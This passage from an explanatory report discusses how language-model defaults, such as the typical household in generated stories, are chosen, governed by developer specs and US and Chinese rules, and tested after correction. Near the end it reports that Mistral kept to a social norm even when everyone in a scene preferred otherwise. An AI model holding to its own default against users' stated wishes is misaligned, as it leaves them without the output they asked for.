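The household example shows why. The table gives the distance of each set of stories from the three targets, in percentage points.

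| Stories | From the country | From the world | From equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Corrected to match the country | 0 | 45 | 20 |
| Corrected to match the world | 45 | 0 | 25 |
| Corrected to equal shares | 20 | 25 | 0 |

Moving to equal shares brings the stories closer to all three targets, so people who disagree about the right target can still agree that this correction is an improvement. The same is true of matching the world shares, though this brings the stories only slightly closer to the national shares. But matching the national shares moves the stories further from the world shares, so someone who prefers the world shares as the target has a reason to object.

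Adding a fourth standard to the comparison could reverse the result, and a more detailed list of households would change the distances. The comparison also gives every mismatch equal weight, although leaving out a household that readers rarely see elsewhere may matter more than leaving out a common one.

Defaults also differ in how much harm they do when they are wrong. A story with the wrong household does little harm, but an answer that sends a frightened child back to the relative who is hurting her could do a great deal. In a separate check, all 16 of KIDLlama's answers named a safe alternative, such as a teacher or school nurse, while none of the answers from the model it started from did so explicitly. Naming a safe alternative is a new default, but it is hard to think of a reasonable standard by which it is worse.

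The purpose of the text can also narrow the choice, as it did with the three aims of pluralism. Dunivin and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They deny that any default is neutral and say there are "only better and worse ways to govern sociocultural reasoning".

### Who sets the defaults

Developers now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Some defaults, such as tone, can change in response to hints in the conversation, while others, such as objectivity, change only when somebody explicitly asks. Neither users nor companies that build on the model can change the hard rules, which are mostly about serious harm.

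Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the company's Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The *Model Spec* (2025) concedes that its defaults won't work for all users and contexts. OpenAI revised it again on August 18, 2026. The *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes covering relationships with teenage users and requests based on false premises, among other things.

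Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior the company intends for its models.

OpenAI's documents use the word "default" slightly differently than this report does. Their defaults include rules about tone and objectivity that somebody wrote down and approved, whereas the typical household in a savings story may be an unintended side effect of training text and worked examples. OpenAI also says its models don't yet fully follow the document, so a published rule is evidence of what the company wants, and only a test can show what the model does.

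A July 2025 US executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to include the principles in their contracts. The order governs federal purchases, so it doesn't directly regulate the chatbots the public uses, but it may still affect them if developers don't want to maintain a separate model for the government.

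China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, go further because they cover services offered to the public. They require these services to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent discrimination on grounds including ethnicity, belief, sex and age.

The American order requires neutrality and the Chinese measures require particular values, but neither specifies which shares a model should use in the household example. A developer could defend national, world or equal shares as both "neutral" and free of discrimination, so in practice the developer still chooses among them, often without noticing.

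### Testing for a replacement default

Suppose the developer has trained the model to include extended families more often, and the share of its savings stories that feature one has risen from 5% to 25%. To find out what else has changed, she needs to run the old and new versions on the same prompts with the same settings.

She should start with bare prompts that weren't used in training, such as requests for stories about a lost dog or a leaking roof. If extended families appear in 25% of the savings stories but still only 5% of these, she has corrected the default for one topic but not in general. She should also test prompts that specify the household, since the Google episode shows that a correction can also affect responses to requests that were already specific.

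A researcher should compare the spread of household sizes as well as the average, and check whether the extended families differ from one another. If every extended family consists of two tired parents and a wise grandmother who keeps coins in a jar, the correction has added many copies of the same household.

The next check is whether the correction leaves out minorities within the group it was meant to serve. In a hypothetical country, 60% of households are extended families. They made up 20% of the households in the model's stories about that country before the correction and 100% after it. The share is still wrong by 40 points, now in the other direction, and the stories no longer include people who live alone.

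The developer should also count details she didn't intend to change, such as the characters' ages, genders, wealth and religion, and who gives the advice. Adding grandparents to the stories might also lead to more village settings, or more daughters-in-law in the kitchen. Training against age discrimination might explain why models slightly favor older workers in their answers about hiring, though nobody has shown this. If she checks 20 unrelated details at the usual 95% confidence level, about one will seem to have changed by chance, so she should repeat any surprising result on a fresh set of stories.

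Finally, she can measure how easily a user can override the new default. After a user writes "she lives alone", the heroine should live alone in practically every story, and the grandmother shouldn't be living with her again three messages later. A hint, such as a one-room flat, should also have some effect. Mistral would do badly on a test like this, judging by its answers in *Whose Norms?*, where it kept to the norm even when everyone in the scene preferred something else. But being able to override a default only helps users who notice it, so a good result here can't make up for a bad one on bare prompts.
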